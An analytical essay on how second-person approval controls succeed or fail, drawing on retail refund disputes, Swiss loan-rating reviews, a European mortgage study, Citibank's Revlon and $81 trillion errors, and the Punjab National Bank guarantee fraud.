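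The chain's chief executive estimated that customers had deshopped half of all returned garments. This was a guess about what customers intended and did at home, so it was hard to check. Recorded losses were "climbing into 6 figures" a year, which is at most about a third of 1% of the company's sales of more than £300 million. The recorded losses may be so much smaller than the estimate suggests partly because staff put worn clothes back on the rail if they still looked new. An assistant manager said she was more lenient with such items because the shop had "not lost anything", although the next customer unknowingly paid for worn clothes.

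Staff looked for creases at the waist and behind the knees, deodorant marks and the smell of smoke or washing powder. If the customer denied wearing the item, staff felt it was only their word against hers. King and colleagues say that the retailer is legally responsible for proving that the customer wore the item and acted dishonestly. This sounds like the standard for accusing someone of theft, and a shop that voluntarily offers refunds on unwanted clothes could presumably refuse one with less proof. But that doesn't help a shop assistant much when the customer takes any refusal as an accusation.

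Some assistants therefore judged the customer as well as the garment. One said she asked a lot of questions and watched for blushing. She would probably give a refund to a very apologetic customer. She took anger as a sign that the customer had something to hide, though angry customers had more success with her superiors.

### Refusals that managers reverse

A customer at the London store wanted a refund for boots she had obviously worn, according to the sales assistant. The customer was aggressive, but the assistant refused and took the boots to the branch manager. The chief executive happened to be in the shop, and the customer got her refund as a "goodwill gesture". The assistant believed the manager would normally have said no. She told the interviewers the reversal had made her look stupid.

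In another case, a customer claimed that a seam had come undone, although the assistant could see a hole and no loose threads. The customer was making a fuss on the shop floor, so a manager accepted the return to keep her calm. A supervisor said that in similar cases she might know the customer had damaged the item, but for £18, with everyone listening, it was better to "just get rid of her".

A customer who failed to persuade the store could ring head office. One employee gave the example of shrunken clothes. Staff would refuse a refund because they believed clothes shrank only when customers washed them incorrectly, but head office would then grant it. A manager who expects head office to reverse her decision has little reason to argue with the customer first.

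Assistants learned from this to challenge fewer returns. One said that before the customer service policy, staff stood their ground more often and called a manager for a judgement, but now they usually gave customers what they wanted. She had decided there was no point in arguing because "it's not my money", though she still thought staff should refuse the most suspicious returns. Another admitted that when the shop was busy, she only glanced at most returns before putting them through.

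Customers complain about refusals but not about improper refunds, so managers mostly review decisions that went against the customer. Suppose that customers bring back 100 worn garments in a month and shop assistants refuse 40. If 20 of those customers complain and the manager gives in to 15, the shop takes back 75 garments, and nobody reviews the 60 that the assistants accepted. If the assistants then give up and refuse only 10, and customers complain and managers give in at the same rates as before, the shop takes back about 94, but reversals fall from 15 to about four. A head office that tracked only reversals might think that assistants and managers had learned to agree on which garments were worn.

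The store's complaint figures have a similar weakness. The branch manager thought complaints had fallen from 150 a month to 30, and she regarded the customer service policy as a success. She also said her staff would probably describe the shop as far more lenient than before. Greater leniency alone could have reduced complaints, just as free desserts can raise satisfaction scores, so the drop doesn't show whether staff had become better at telling a faulty dress from a worn one.

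### Why one complaint can outweigh many refunds

Head office staff may give in because they hear about refunds mainly when something goes wrong. Appriss Retail's *Breaking the “Receipts Equal Safe” Assumption* (2026) describes the experience of an unnamed manager who oversaw returns fraud at a chain with more than 2,000 stores. Executives there might hear a complaint about a refused return only once or twice a quarter, but they remembered the company's anti-fraud software for those complaints rather than for the refunds it had rightly blocked.

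The manager responded by letting local leaders override the software's refusals, partly as a "pressure release valve" that kept complaints from reaching executives. This override exists so that an insistent customer can get a refund, whereas manager overrides are usually meant to make refunds harder to get. Appriss sells returns software and has an interest in reassuring executives who worry about upsetting customers. But its account helps explain why a store manager might approve a refund she doubts, since she will hear about it if the customer complains to executives and probably won't if the refund was fraudulent.

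The manager also recommended tracking how often stores used overrides during a regional trial. That number would be more useful alongside an inspection of the returned goods, because a store with many overrides might have weak managers or software that rejects honest customers' returns.

Supervisors can also affect how staff cope with the pressure. *How can supervisors help frontline employees* reports two experiments in which full-time hotel employees responded to scenarios about difficult customers. Verbal aggression made them more inclined to retaliate and more stressed about their role. Excessive demands led them to dwell more on the encounter and made them more inclined to withdraw. In the second experiment, the supervisor either empowered the employee, gave directions or did not get involved. Empowering and directive supervisors both reduced the draining effects of excessive demands.

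The result suggests that a supervisor can help either by trusting the employee's judgement or by giving clear instructions. The London assistants had neither for long, because the returns policy required them to refuse worn clothes, but managers accepted the clothes under the customer service policy. However, the hotel experiments measured how employees expected to feel and act, and none of the three types of supervisor overruled the employee in front of the customer.

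### Evidence about the approver's own decision

These studies mostly cover frontline staff and customers. Employees in the American survey reported what they gave away, and those in the German survey answered questions about their supervisors as well as themselves. Supervisors weren't given a mix of good and bad requests to see how many bad ones they approved, so the studies don't show how often a second person misses a bad request.

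The London interviews come closest, but they can't provide a rate either. Most accounts of reversals came from assistants, who had more reason to remember being overruled than being backed by a manager. King and colleagues heard about successful refusals only from senior employees, including the branch manager, who had turned away a customer with a crumpled and marked blouse. Managers may resist pressure better than assistants do, perhaps because they have more authority, or they may prefer to tell interviewers about the customers they stood up to.

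Not every reversal was a mistake. An assistant who is sure that a customer tore a seam may be wrong, and a shop may sensibly prefer to refund £18 rather than argue in front of a queue. A manager who decides this openly is using her authority to make a concession. It becomes a problem for the control when she records only "faulty" as the reason, because a later reviewer can't tell whether she approved the refund because the seam was faulty or because the customer shouted.

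The supervisor who wanted to get rid of the customer said she could know that a return was illegitimate and still accept it. A better photograph of the damage or a fuller purchase history would not have changed her decision, because she already knew the return was illegitimate. She might have decided differently if she had examined the garment away from the customer. A chain could test this by sending a randomly chosen half of its disputed returns to a manager who never meets the customer, and comparing her decisions with those of managers at the counter.

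## Loan ratings that need a second signature at six Swiss banks

Bank lending offers better evidence than shop refunds about the second person's decision, because a bank can record the first person's proposal, the second person's changes and whether the borrower later defaulted. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) analysed such records from six Swiss retail banks. The records cover 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers proposed for 3,661 small firms between 2006 and 2013. About 77% of the ratings needed approval from a credit officer, who acted as the checker.

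In the study, loan officers proposed more generous ratings when they knew a credit officer would review their proposals. Credit officers reversed only part of this generosity, mostly where it was easy to see.

### From a firm's accounts to its rating

Ratings run from 1, for the firms most likely to default, to 8, for the safest, and each step is called a notch. A better rating can get a firm a larger loan or a lower interest rate. All six banks used the same software and followed the same steps:

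1. The loan officer enters the firm's financial statements, age and repayment history, and the software turns them into a financial score between 0 and 1.
2. The loan officer answers seven questions about the quality of the firm's management and the outlook for its business and industry, usually by choosing "below average", "average" or "above average". The software combines the answers with the financial score to calculate a rating.
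3. The loan officer can override the calculated rating by any number of notches, up or down, but has to file a report giving reasons. "Bank-specific reasons" is an acceptable one.
4. If the bank's rules require approval, a credit officer reviews the whole file and either accepts the proposed rating or changes it. Otherwise, the loan officer's proposal is final.

An override here is the proposer's own act, unlike a manager override at a till.

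The seven answers make no difference to the calculated rating if a firm's financial score is below 0.75. Above that their influence grows, and above 0.875 only the answers can move the rating. Loan officers had no formal training in these rules but could probably work out most of them by using the tool, according to Schaller's 2013 dissertation, *Aspects of Stability in the Financial Sector*, which includes an earlier version of the study, with 3,360 ratings.

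At all six banks, a loan officer's pay depended at least indirectly on how much she lent, so she gained from a rating that made a loan easier to grant. Credit officers earned nothing extra for volume, and their evaluations took loan quality into account. But Schaller writes that the approver could be the loan officer's colleague or superior as well as someone from an independent department. A colleague who was also trying to increase lending would have had less reason to object than a credit officer.

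Loan officers knew in advance which ratings needed approval, because the rules depended on their own rank and on how much the bank stood to lose if the client defaulted.

### Higher proposals when someone will review them

Brown and colleagues compared each proposed rating with the one the firm would have received if the loan officer had answered "average" to all seven questions and made no override. They called the difference discretion. For example, a bakery might get a 5 with all-average answers. If the loan officer rates its management highly enough to raise the calculated rating to 6, then overrides it to 7, the officer has used two notches of discretion.

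On average, discretion added 0.28 notches to ratings that needed approval and 0.06 to ratings that didn't. To allow for differences between firms and between loan officers, the researchers estimated this equation:

Dᵢⱼₜ = αₜ + β₁Aⱼₜ + β₂Xⱼₜ + β₃Zᵢₜ + ε

D is the discretion that loan officer i used for firm j in year t. α covers anything that affected all ratings in that year, such as a recession. A is 1 if the rating needed approval and 0 if it didn't. X is the firm's financial score, size, industry and the number of times the bank had rated it. Z is the loan officer's gender and experience with the tool. ε is the variation these don't explain. The important number is β₁, the extra discretion associated with needing approval when the other measured factors are the same.

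The estimate of β₁ was 0.197 notches, the same as raising about one rating in five by one notch. The effect was smallest for firms with weak accounts (0.098), whose ratings could be changed only by an override, and largest for firms with strong accounts (0.261), whose ratings depended most on the seven answers. It was about the same in the first year after a bank adopted the software as in later years, so unfamiliarity with the software doesn't explain the effect.

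Across the six banks, loan officers did not appear to put in less effort when someone else had the final say. If they had, they should have answered "average" more often and made fewer overrides, but neither happened to a significant degree.

### Open overrides and answers that nobody can check

Credit officers accepted most proposals unchanged. For each notch that discretion added to a proposed rating, they lowered the rating by about an eighth of a notch on average. They took back about a sixth of a notch when the added notch came from an open override. When it came from the seven answers, they took back about a 70th, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

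Overrides are easy to spot because the proposed rating differs from the calculated one and the file contains a report explaining why. An answer of "above average" for management has neither of these signs, and a credit officer who has never met the owner has little to compare it with. Schaller divided the questions into four about the firm and three about its industry. Approval was associated with a rise of 0.065 in the score for the firm, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.037 in the score for the industry. This fits the idea that loan officers exaggerate most where checking is hardest, since a credit officer can check an industry answer against the answers for similar firms. But the margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

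Experienced loan officers relied more on the answers. Brown and colleagues split the ratings by whether the loan officer had already completed more than about 22 ratings. The table shows how many extra notches went with approval in each group.

| How the proposed rating rose | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Through the seven answers | 0.045 | 0.129 |
| Through overrides | 0.160 | 0.072 |
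| Total | 0.205 | 0.201 |

Experienced loan officers inflated ratings by the same amount as the others, but did more of it where credit officers rarely made corrections, which suggests that they learned where to inflate. Only 126 of the 580 loan officers are in the experienced group, though, and people who rate many firms may differ in other ways. They may also have found that changing an answer is less work than writing a report to justify an override.

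The experienced officers' method gained them little. If credit officers reverse a sixth of override notches and hardly any others, both groups keep most of their rating inflation, about 0.18 of 0.205 notches for the less experienced officers and about 0.19 of 0.201 for the experienced ones.

Credit officers also lowered some ratings by amounts that did not depend on the loan officer's discretion. Together, all their changes lowered the ratings they reviewed by 0.12 notches on average. That leaves about 0.16 of the original 0.28, which is still more than the 0.06 for ratings that nobody reviewed.

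Brown and colleagues found no sign that credit officers kept track of which loan officers usually proposed high ratings and discounted those loan officers' next proposals, though doing so could have improved their decisions. Credit officers reversed about the same share of each notch from habitually generous loan officers as from the rest. Loan officers also did not propose lower ratings immediately after a correction. Schaller had reported that frequently corrected loan officers became more generous, but he looked at their whole history of corrections rather than just the latest one.

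Brown and colleagues interpret these results using an economic theory by Navin Kartik, in which people exaggerate to a decision-maker who expects it and discounts what they say. If the credit officer lowers every rating, an accurate rating ends up too low, so even an honest loan officer has a reason to exaggerate.

### Whether approval made ratings more informative

Two of the banks could supply data on which firms later defaulted, with 161 defaults among 3,889 ratings. Firms whose ratings loan officers raised defaulted less often than their accounts alone would suggest, as expected if the officers' discretion reflects real knowledge. Each notch by which officers raised a rating went with a default rate about 1.4 percentage points lower when the rating didn't need approval and 1.3 points lower when it did.

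Proposed ratings that needed approval were therefore higher, but they separated safer firms from riskier ones about as well as those that didn't. This can happen because raising every firm's rating by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. Brown and colleagues also suggest that loan officers inflated ratings selectively, for clients who were more likely to deserve a better one. The bank may still lose money if a firm gets a lower interest rate than its risk justifies.

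Credit officers' corrections had practically no relation to default. If credit officers had been good at spotting weak firms, the firms they marked down should have defaulted more often than the others. The estimate is precise enough to rule out that a one-notch correction predicted default as well as a one-notch change made at the loan officer's discretion. But marking a firm down might lead the bank to lend it less or ask for more collateral, which could prevent a default that the credit officer had correctly expected.

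In Schaller's data, ratings that needed approval took an average of 19 days to complete, compared with about two days for the others. A few very slow cases raise the average, and the banks that required approval may have been slower anyway.

### How much six banks can prove

The banks didn't choose at random which ratings to review. Firms whose ratings needed approval were larger, with average assets of about 811,000 Swiss francs compared with 582,000 for other firms, although their financial scores were almost identical. Brown and colleagues controlled for size. They also dropped six of the 12 banks in their data because an override at those banks automatically triggered a review, so generous proposals would have caused the reviews rather than the other way round.

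A harder problem is that most of the comparison is between banks, so anything else that differed between them could explain the result, such as stronger sales bonuses at the banks that required approval. Three banks reviewed at least 90% of their ratings and two reviewed almost none. The researchers repeated the analysis with only one bank that reviewed nearly everything and the two that reviewed almost nothing, and got a larger estimate, 0.237. But these banks had little in common. The first had 233 loan officers for 3,548 ratings, while one of the others had nine for 1,016. The margins of error also account for similarities between ratings by the same loan officer but not between loan officers at the same bank, so the result is probably less certain than it looks.

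Only one bank had a real mix, requiring approval for 74% of its ratings. Comparing ratings within this bank removes differences in bonuses and policies between employers. The estimate there is 0.093, less than half the overall figure of 0.197, and its margin of error includes both zero and 0.197. If the researchers leave out the loan officer's experience and gender, the estimate rises to 0.164 and becomes statistically significant. They attribute the weaker figure to the close link between experience and approval at this bank, which makes the two hard to separate. That is a fair explanation, but the 0.164 may then partly reflect inexperience, since less experienced loan officers in the full sample generally used more discretion.

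In Schaller's data, loan officers gave more favourable answers when ratings needed approval, even for firms with financial scores below 0.75, whose ratings the answers couldn't affect. Officers who didn't know this might have inflated the answers anyway. But the same pattern would appear if banks that required approval had more optimistic loan officers.

The evidence that approval causes rating inflation is therefore suggestive. The evidence about which changes credit officers reverse is stronger, because it comes from comparing decisions by the same officer, using only ratings the officers reviewed.

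### Mortgages that needed a risk manager's approval

A study of mortgages is much more favourable to second-person approval. In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) examined about 76,000 applications to a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. Loan officers earned more if they lent more. Risk managers received a fixed salary, and the bank blamed them if too many borrowers defaulted.

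The bank's software sorted applications by the borrower's rating, which at this bank ran from 1 (best) to 12 (worst), and by the loan as a percentage of the property's value. Loan officers could grant safer loans themselves, but a risk manager had to approve riskier ones. Until April 2009, only loans for more than the property's value needed the risk manager's approval. In May 2009 the bank added several other groups, including borrowers rated 6 to 8 who wanted to borrow between 90% and 100% of the property's value. The table compares two ratings within that 90–100% band.

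| Borrower's rating | Needed a risk manager's approval? | Defaults before May 2009 | Defaults from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Never | 9.36% | 4.36% |
| 6 | From May 2009 | 14.15% | 2.54% |

Defaults fell in both groups, probably because the economy was recovering, but they fell much further among the borrowers whose applications now went to a risk manager. Berg compared all the newly covered groups with the rest using difference-in-differences, the same method used in the restaurant monitoring study. Requiring approval cut the odds of default within two years by about 59%. In the published version of the study (2015), Berg also reports a reduction in default rates of more than 50%.

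Berg also used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off, because some other event in May 2009 might have helped only the riskier borrowers. Borrowers rated 6 should default more often than those rated 5, and they did before the change. Once the 6s needed approval, they defaulted less often than the 5s. Using this method, Berg estimated that requiring approval reduced the odds of default by about 66%. Bank staff told Berg that the thresholds had no other use, such as setting interest rates.

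Loan officers could have distorted the comparison by adjusting an application until it no longer needed approval, for example by slightly changing the requested amount. The bank's system kept the original figures, so Berg could use them to identify which applications should have gone to a risk manager. The estimated reduction shrank only slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, but the margin of error was wider.

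Risk managers accepted about 80% of the applications that reached them. Berg roughly estimates that 15% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted within two years, compared with 2.5% of those accepted. At the bank's typical margin of about one percentage point a year, lending to the rejected group would almost certainly have lost money. Some of the reduction in defaults may have come from loan officers preparing stronger applications when they expected a review, rather than from rejections.

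### Why the mortgage reviewers may have done better

Berg measured how many of the bank's loans went bad, whereas Brown and colleagues tested whether corrections to a rating predicted default but didn't estimate whether requiring approval reduced defaults. In their data, 3.7% of the firms whose ratings needed approval defaulted, compared with 5.6% of the others, but that comparison doesn't adjust for differences between the firms. In Schaller's smaller sample, the two rates were almost equal. Approval at the Swiss banks might have prevented some bad loans even if the corrections didn't predict default.

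The mortgage reviewers also had more to check, since they received the income statement and the property appraisal. In one of Berg's examples, an applicant's rental income appeared twice in the file, and as a gross figure that included utilities and heating. The risk manager corrected the income figure and rejected the loan because the remaining income was too low. A Swiss reviewer could not use a firm's accounts in the same way to catch an overgenerous "above average" rating for management.

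A mortgage reviewer could refuse the loan, while a Swiss credit officer could change only the rating, which was one of several factors that determined the loan's terms. The mortgage bank sent only 11% of applications to risk managers, choosing those that looked risky. The Swiss banks sent 77% of ratings for approval, so their reviewers may have given each one less attention, though neither study measured whether reviewers were tired.

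Opposed incentives alone can't explain the difference, because both studies describe them. The incentives may have been more opposed at the mortgage bank, where the reviewer was always a risk manager and never a fellow loan officer. Each loan officer there also always dealt with the same risk manager. This could make collusion easier, but it gave the risk manager a chance to learn which loan officers to trust.

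Berg attributes the fall in defaults to the opposed incentives. He argues against the explanation that risk managers were just more experienced, because their approval helped as much with experienced loan officers as with inexperienced ones. But he had no comparison group of applications reviewed by a second loan officer with the same sales bonus, so the study can't separate the effect of opposed interests from the effect of a second look.

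Mortgage reviewers also had to assess claims that they couldn't settle from the file alone. A couple aged 30, both on fixed-term contracts and with no savings for the purchase, applied for €500,000. Whether they would keep earning enough was as much a matter of judgement as the quality of a firm's management. The risk manager asked for their CVs, saw top grades from good universities and internships at well-known firms, and approved the loan. A Swiss credit officer could similarly ask to see a firm's order book before accepting that its outlook was above average.

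## Bank payments that went wrong despite a second check

Two transactions at Citibank got past everyone assigned to check them. At Punjab National Bank in India, prosecutors say, a branch official sent fraudulent guarantees for about six years through a system that was supposed to require two people. Payments should be easier to check than loans, because the bank knows how much it meant to send and to whom, whereas even a careful loan reviewer can be wrong about whether a borrower will repay.

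### The principal that left Citibank

In 2016 the cosmetics company Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion from a group of lenders. Citibank was the administrative agent, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, five of the lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a new one, and Revlon had agreed to pay every lender the interest owed so far, about $7.8 million in all. The unpaid principal wasn't due until 2023. Citibank meant to send only the interest.

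Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, made it awkward to pay interest to all of Revlon's lenders without also repaying the principal. According to the law firm Cadwalader's summary of the later court case, the easiest method was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to a "wash account", an internal account for entries that involve no cash. Flexcube sent any payment out of the bank as a wire unless somebody overrode the default, so the staff had to override it to stop the principal from going out too.

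The payment went through Citibank's six-eye procedure, in which an approver makes a final check after the maker and checker. Judge Jesse Furman, who decided the case in federal court in New York, described each person's actions in his findings of fact.

According to Citibank's manual, the maker had to tick three boxes, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal", and enter the wash account's number beside each to keep the principal inside the bank. The maker ticked only "principal", because he believed that was enough. The checker looked at the entry, believed the same thing and emailed the approver for permission to go ahead. The approver saw that the principal was marked for the wash account, also believed it would stay in the bank, and told the checker to proceed.

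When the checker was completing the release of the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue, but didn't show the amount. He was expecting $7.8 million to go out, so he clicked yes. About $894 million of Citibank's own money went to the lenders along with the interest.

A warning helps only if it is more likely to appear when something is wrong. The same warning would have appeared if the maker had ticked all three boxes, so it gave the checker no reason to change his mind. A line that read "total leaving the bank: $902 million" would have contradicted what all three people believed.

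The maker, checker and approver all inspected the settings rather than rubber-stamping the payment. But they worked out the result in their heads using the same wrong rule, so the checker and the approver both missed the mistake. The approver looked for what he thought mattered and found it. If the maker had also forgotten the "principal" box, the checker or the approver would probably have noticed. When the approver learned the next morning that the principal had gone out, he still did not see the mistake and first reported a fault in Flexcube.

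The belief may have lasted because staff rarely had a chance to test it. According to Cadwalader, the vast majority of Citibank's wires were payments to outside parties, which don't need to be diverted. The three people were also not fully independent of one another. FX News Group's *Citibank presents witness list in $900M payment error lawsuit* says that the checker was employed by Wipro, an outsourcing company, but worked only for Citibank and under the approver's supervision. A checker in that position might hesitate to question his supervisor's understanding of the software, but nothing in the findings suggests that this one had doubts, and an independent checker with the same belief would have passed the payment too.

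Some lenders returned the money, but others refused. In February 2021, Furman ruled that these lenders could keep about $500 million because they were owed the debt and had no reason to suspect a mistake. An appeals court ruled for Citibank in September 2022, as East & Partners' *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal* (2022) reports.

The mistaken payments looked ordinary to the lenders. Flexcube had calculated the amounts from the loan records, so each lender received what it was owed to the penny. Anyone who checked the payments against the loan balances would have found that they matched. Furman reasoned that an amount even slightly off would have suggested a typing mistake, and no witness on either side could recall a bank accidentally wiring the exact amounts outstanding on a loan.

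### The $81 trillion credit

Citi made its next well-known error, which was much easier to see, in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025) first reported the error in the *Financial Times*, in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, using an internal account of the event and people familiar with it.

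The trouble started in mid-March, when a screen for possible sanctions violations blocked four transactions, worth $280 in total, on their way to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system. Citi's technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a back-up screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen came already filled with 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete and didn't. (This can't be the full explanation, since 280 followed by 15 zeros is 280 quadrillion.)

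A second official, assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next morning, also missed the error. Catching it required no knowledge of the software. The $81 trillion credit was about 540 times Citi's market value, which Lake (2025) puts at about $150 billion in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*.

We can only guess why this checker didn't catch the error. Gandel and Franklin describe the screen that the maker used but not what the checker looked at. If the amount appeared as a long string of digits without commas, someone concentrating on the account number could have missed it. The checker may also have known that these were four tiny payments, already cleared after a sanctions check, and seen the re-entry as a formality. Or the checker may not have looked at all. Lake interviewed a consultant who suggested gaps in training, badly set alerts or complacency,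 but who had no inside knowledge of the case.

In both of Citi's errors, staff were using a workaround. In 2020 they entered a loan exchange as a repayment, and in 2024 they used an unfamiliar screen. The bank still required its usual approvals, but the approvers had little experience of what a correct entry looked like when staff used these workarounds. A bank might reasonably scrutinize workarounds more than routine payments, even when the intended sum is trivial, as with the $280.

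About 90 minutes after the $81 trillion reached the customer's account, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citi reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank. Citi told *Fortune* that it could not have executed a payment of that size. It said its detective controls had promptly found the error between two of its own ledger accounts, and that its "preventative controls would have also stopped any funds leaving the bank".

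That is easy to believe of $81 trillion, which no bank could pay, but it's less reassuring about a mistake of ordinary size. In 2020 Citibank's controls failed to stop $894 million from going out, presumably because a bank that administers large loans sometimes sends wires that big. An upper limit stops absurd amounts but not plausible ones, so a bank that relies on one still needs somebody to notice when $280 becomes $280,000.

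The limit also came late in the process. If software could block $81 trillion from leaving the bank, it could presumably have rejected that figure when the maker typed it, so the two people would not have had to notice the error.

Citi had 13 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2023 and 10 in 2024, according to an internal report that Gandel and Franklin saw. They define a near miss as a payment in which the bank processes the wrong amount but can recover the money. In another case, The Washington Times (2025) reports, an employee pasted an account number into the field for the dollar amount, and the bank found the error the next business day. Former regulators and risk managers told the *Financial Times* that near misses above $1 billion were unusual in American banking. But banks don't have to report them, so nobody can reliably compare Citi with its rivals. The totals also can't be used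 to calculate how often checkers fail, because they don't include the wrong amounts that checkers stopped.

### How Punjab National Bank was meant to issue guarantees

The case at Punjab National Bank (PNB), a large bank majority-owned by the Indian government, concerns alleged dishonesty, whereas Citi's staff were trying to send the right amounts. On 14 February 2018, PNB told India's stock exchanges that it had found a fraud of 113.94 billion rupees (about $1.8 billion), according to ISAS's *The Punjab National Bank Fraud in India* (2018). The total covered companies linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi and to his uncle, Mehul Choksi.

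The alleged fraud used letters of undertaking, in which PNB promised a foreign bank that it would repay a loan if PNB's customer didn't. The judgment on India's request to extradite Modi from Britain, *The Government of India V Nirav Deepak Modi* (Goozée, 2022), includes a PNB manager's description to investigators of the proper procedure.

1. An importer in India applies for a guarantee and supplies invoices, shipping papers and other evidence of what it is buying.
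2. The head of the PNB branch approves the guarantee if it falls within the importer's credit limit. An importer without a sufficient limit must deposit 110% of the amount in cash.
3. The branch's foreign exchange staff send the guarantee to the foreign bank over SWIFT, the network through which banks exchange payment instructions.
4. At the same time, they record the guarantee in PNB's core banking system, its main electronic ledger, and charge the importer a commission.
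5. The foreign bank pays the supplier. On the due date the importer repays the loan with interest, and if it fails to, PNB must pay.

The SWIFT message alone was enough to commit Punjab National Bank (PNB) to a guarantee. A foreign bank that received the message would lend even if the branch head had not approved the guarantee and no one had entered it in the ledger.

Prosecutors say that Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager at PNB's Brady House branch in Mumbai, used this gap to help Modi's companies. *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (Gujarathi, 2025), a ruling from the Mumbai court hearing the case, summarises the prosecution's allegation that bank officials fraudulently issued 1,214 letters worth about $3.73 billion between 2011 and 2017. The companies had no approved credit limit, did not deposit the cash and did not appear in the ledger as owing anything. Most of the letters caused no loss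 at the time, because the companies used new loans to repay old ones. PNB's loss on Modi's three firms came from the last 150 letters, worth about $1 billion, which nobody repaid.

### Two roles and one set of hands

PNB's rules required two people for each SWIFT message. Reuters' *PNB fraud* (2018) describes how this worked at Brady House, based on court documents filed by India's Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) and interviews with bank executives. Shetty had passwords that let him both send and review a message. In at least some instances, a more junior official could do the same. It is unclear from the accounts how many of the 1,214 letters one person both sent and approved, or how Shetty got the passwords.

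For each of those messages, the SWIFT system would have registered a maker and a checker, much as a till registers a manager's approval when a cashier types a borrowed code. The CBI named the junior official as Manoj Kharat. His uncle told Reuters that Kharat was "just following orders of superiors" and didn't know what he was doing. If that is true, even the messages both men handled had no real checker.

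A senior PNB executive told Reuters that sharing passwords was not best practice but happened in busy Indian banks. He said that with a crowd of customers each morning, "you look for shortcuts", and colleagues do each other's work. This may explain why a shared password at Brady House alarmed nobody.

Shetty also stayed at the branch from 2010 to 2017, although PNB normally rotated its staff. Rotation is a slow second check, because a successor has to make sense of the predecessor's files. In this case the files contained few papers. An employee of Modi's group told investigators that he delivered the application papers to Shetty, then collected the bank's original set a few days later on his own boss's instructions.

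Bank staff discovered the arrangement after Shetty retired in May 2017. In January 2018, Modi's companies asked the branch for new letters. An official told them to deposit the full amount in cash, and they objected that they had never had to before. Staff then found that eight letters from the previous year were about to fall due but were not recorded in the ledger. They searched for others that Shetty had issued, and PNB complained to the CBI on 29 January.

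No court has yet convicted Modi, and he disputes the story. His lawyers told the London court that PNB had knowingly given his companies an unsecured credit facility for years and that many employees had signed off on it. They pointed out that the branch issued six more letters after Shetty had left. A colleague in the foreign exchange department confirmed that she had issued these. She said that her manager had not told her the companies lacked a credit limit, and that she had struggled to enter the letters in the ledger until January. Goozée only had to decide whether there was a case to answer, and he allowed the extradition to proceed. In March 2026 the High Court refused to reopen Modi's appeal, according to Three Raymond Buildings' *Nirav Modi application to reopen extradition appeal refused* (2026).

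If the defence is right, more people at PNB knew about the letters than prosecutors allege, and the case is less about one official deceiving his employer. Second-person approval would still have failed, because colleagues would have let the letters go out knowing that the customer had no credit limit.

### Warnings that PNB received in 2016

PNB had warning of the weakness well before January 2018. Its ledger was not connected to SWIFT, so staff had to log each message by hand, and unlogged messages did not appear in the bank's books. On 3 August 2016 the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), told banks to audit their SWIFT systems. A week later it warned them about a similar fraud elsewhere, and advised them to consider linking the two systems and requiring a third level of authorisation for large transactions. An RBI officer later said in evidence that PNB should have been comparing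 its SWIFT messages with its ledger every day.

Gujarathi's ruling, which discharged a former executive director of PNB from the case, describes the bank's response. Senior staff met within days and discussed linking the systems. The IT department decided to wait until it upgraded the ledger software, and the chief executive approved the delay on 23 August. Head office also wrote to the branches that dealt in foreign exchange and asked them to report back.

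This second measure was flawed because head office relied on branches to report their own compliance, and Gujarathi lists incorrect compliance reports among the causes of the fraud. In October 2016 the RBI sent PNB an urgent questionnaire on the subject. A general manager replied that staff sent SWIFT messages only after making the ledger entry, that the system allowed no other order, and that branches were reconciling the two. Gujarathi describes the reply as false. Roy reports in *Top executives at fraud-hit PNB misled RBI, CBI alleges* that the CBI accuses senior executives of misleading the central bank.

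Shetty issued all 150 unpaid letters between February and May 2017, after these warnings. Prompt action would not necessarily have saved PNB $1 billion, because the companies were repaying old loans with new ones, and many letters would have been left unpaid whenever the bank stopped issuing them. Acting in 2016 would have kept the unpaid amount from growing, if it was still growing, and would have let PNB start recovering the money earlier.

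Gujarathi blames the branch and its auditors. He notes that PNB had about 7,000 branches and that an executive director in Delhi could not be expected to watch one of them. But PNB's own investigators blamed some of the delay in discovering the fraud on lapses in head office's credit review and international banking units in Delhi, according to The Quint, an Indian news site. The two views are compatible because the ruling concerned one man's criminal liability, not how well his colleagues had run the bank.

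A senior RBI official, quoted by Firstpost, acknowledged that neither the auditors nor the central bank's inspectors had pointed the problem out in six years. One of PNB's external auditors told Reuters that auditors could not have detected the letters because they were "off-books". An auditor who read only the ledger could not have found them, but the messages were still in the SWIFT system. The RBI had recommended linking the systems but had not required banks to do it.

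### Reconciliation as an independent source of information

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same events and investigating any difference. A checker who reviews an entry usually sees what the maker typed. Someone who reconciles accounts also uses a record that the maker may not have touched, so a mistake or a lie escapes notice only if it is in both records. This is one way to give a second check the independence it needs to be useful.

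| Case | Records to compare | What the comparison would show | When the bank noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revlon payment | Cash from Revlon and cash sent to lenders | About $8 million in, about $902 million out | The next day |
| $81 trillion credit | Account balances and the sums that should be in them | Far more money than the bank has | 90 minutes after posting |
| PNB guarantees | SWIFT messages sent and guarantees in the ledger | Hundreds of messages with no matching entry | After about six years |

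The employee who caught the $81 trillion error didn't need to be more careful than the checker, because a balance inflated by that much is harder to miss than one entry among many on a payments screen. The employee also had no reason to assume that a colleague had already dealt with it.

The Revlon payment shows that a second check depends on which records the payment is compared with. The wires would have matched the loan balances perfectly, because Flexcube had used those balances to calculate the wires. The useful comparison was with the money Revlon had sent that day. The loan records showed how much the lenders were owed, but not that Citibank meant to pay them only the interest.

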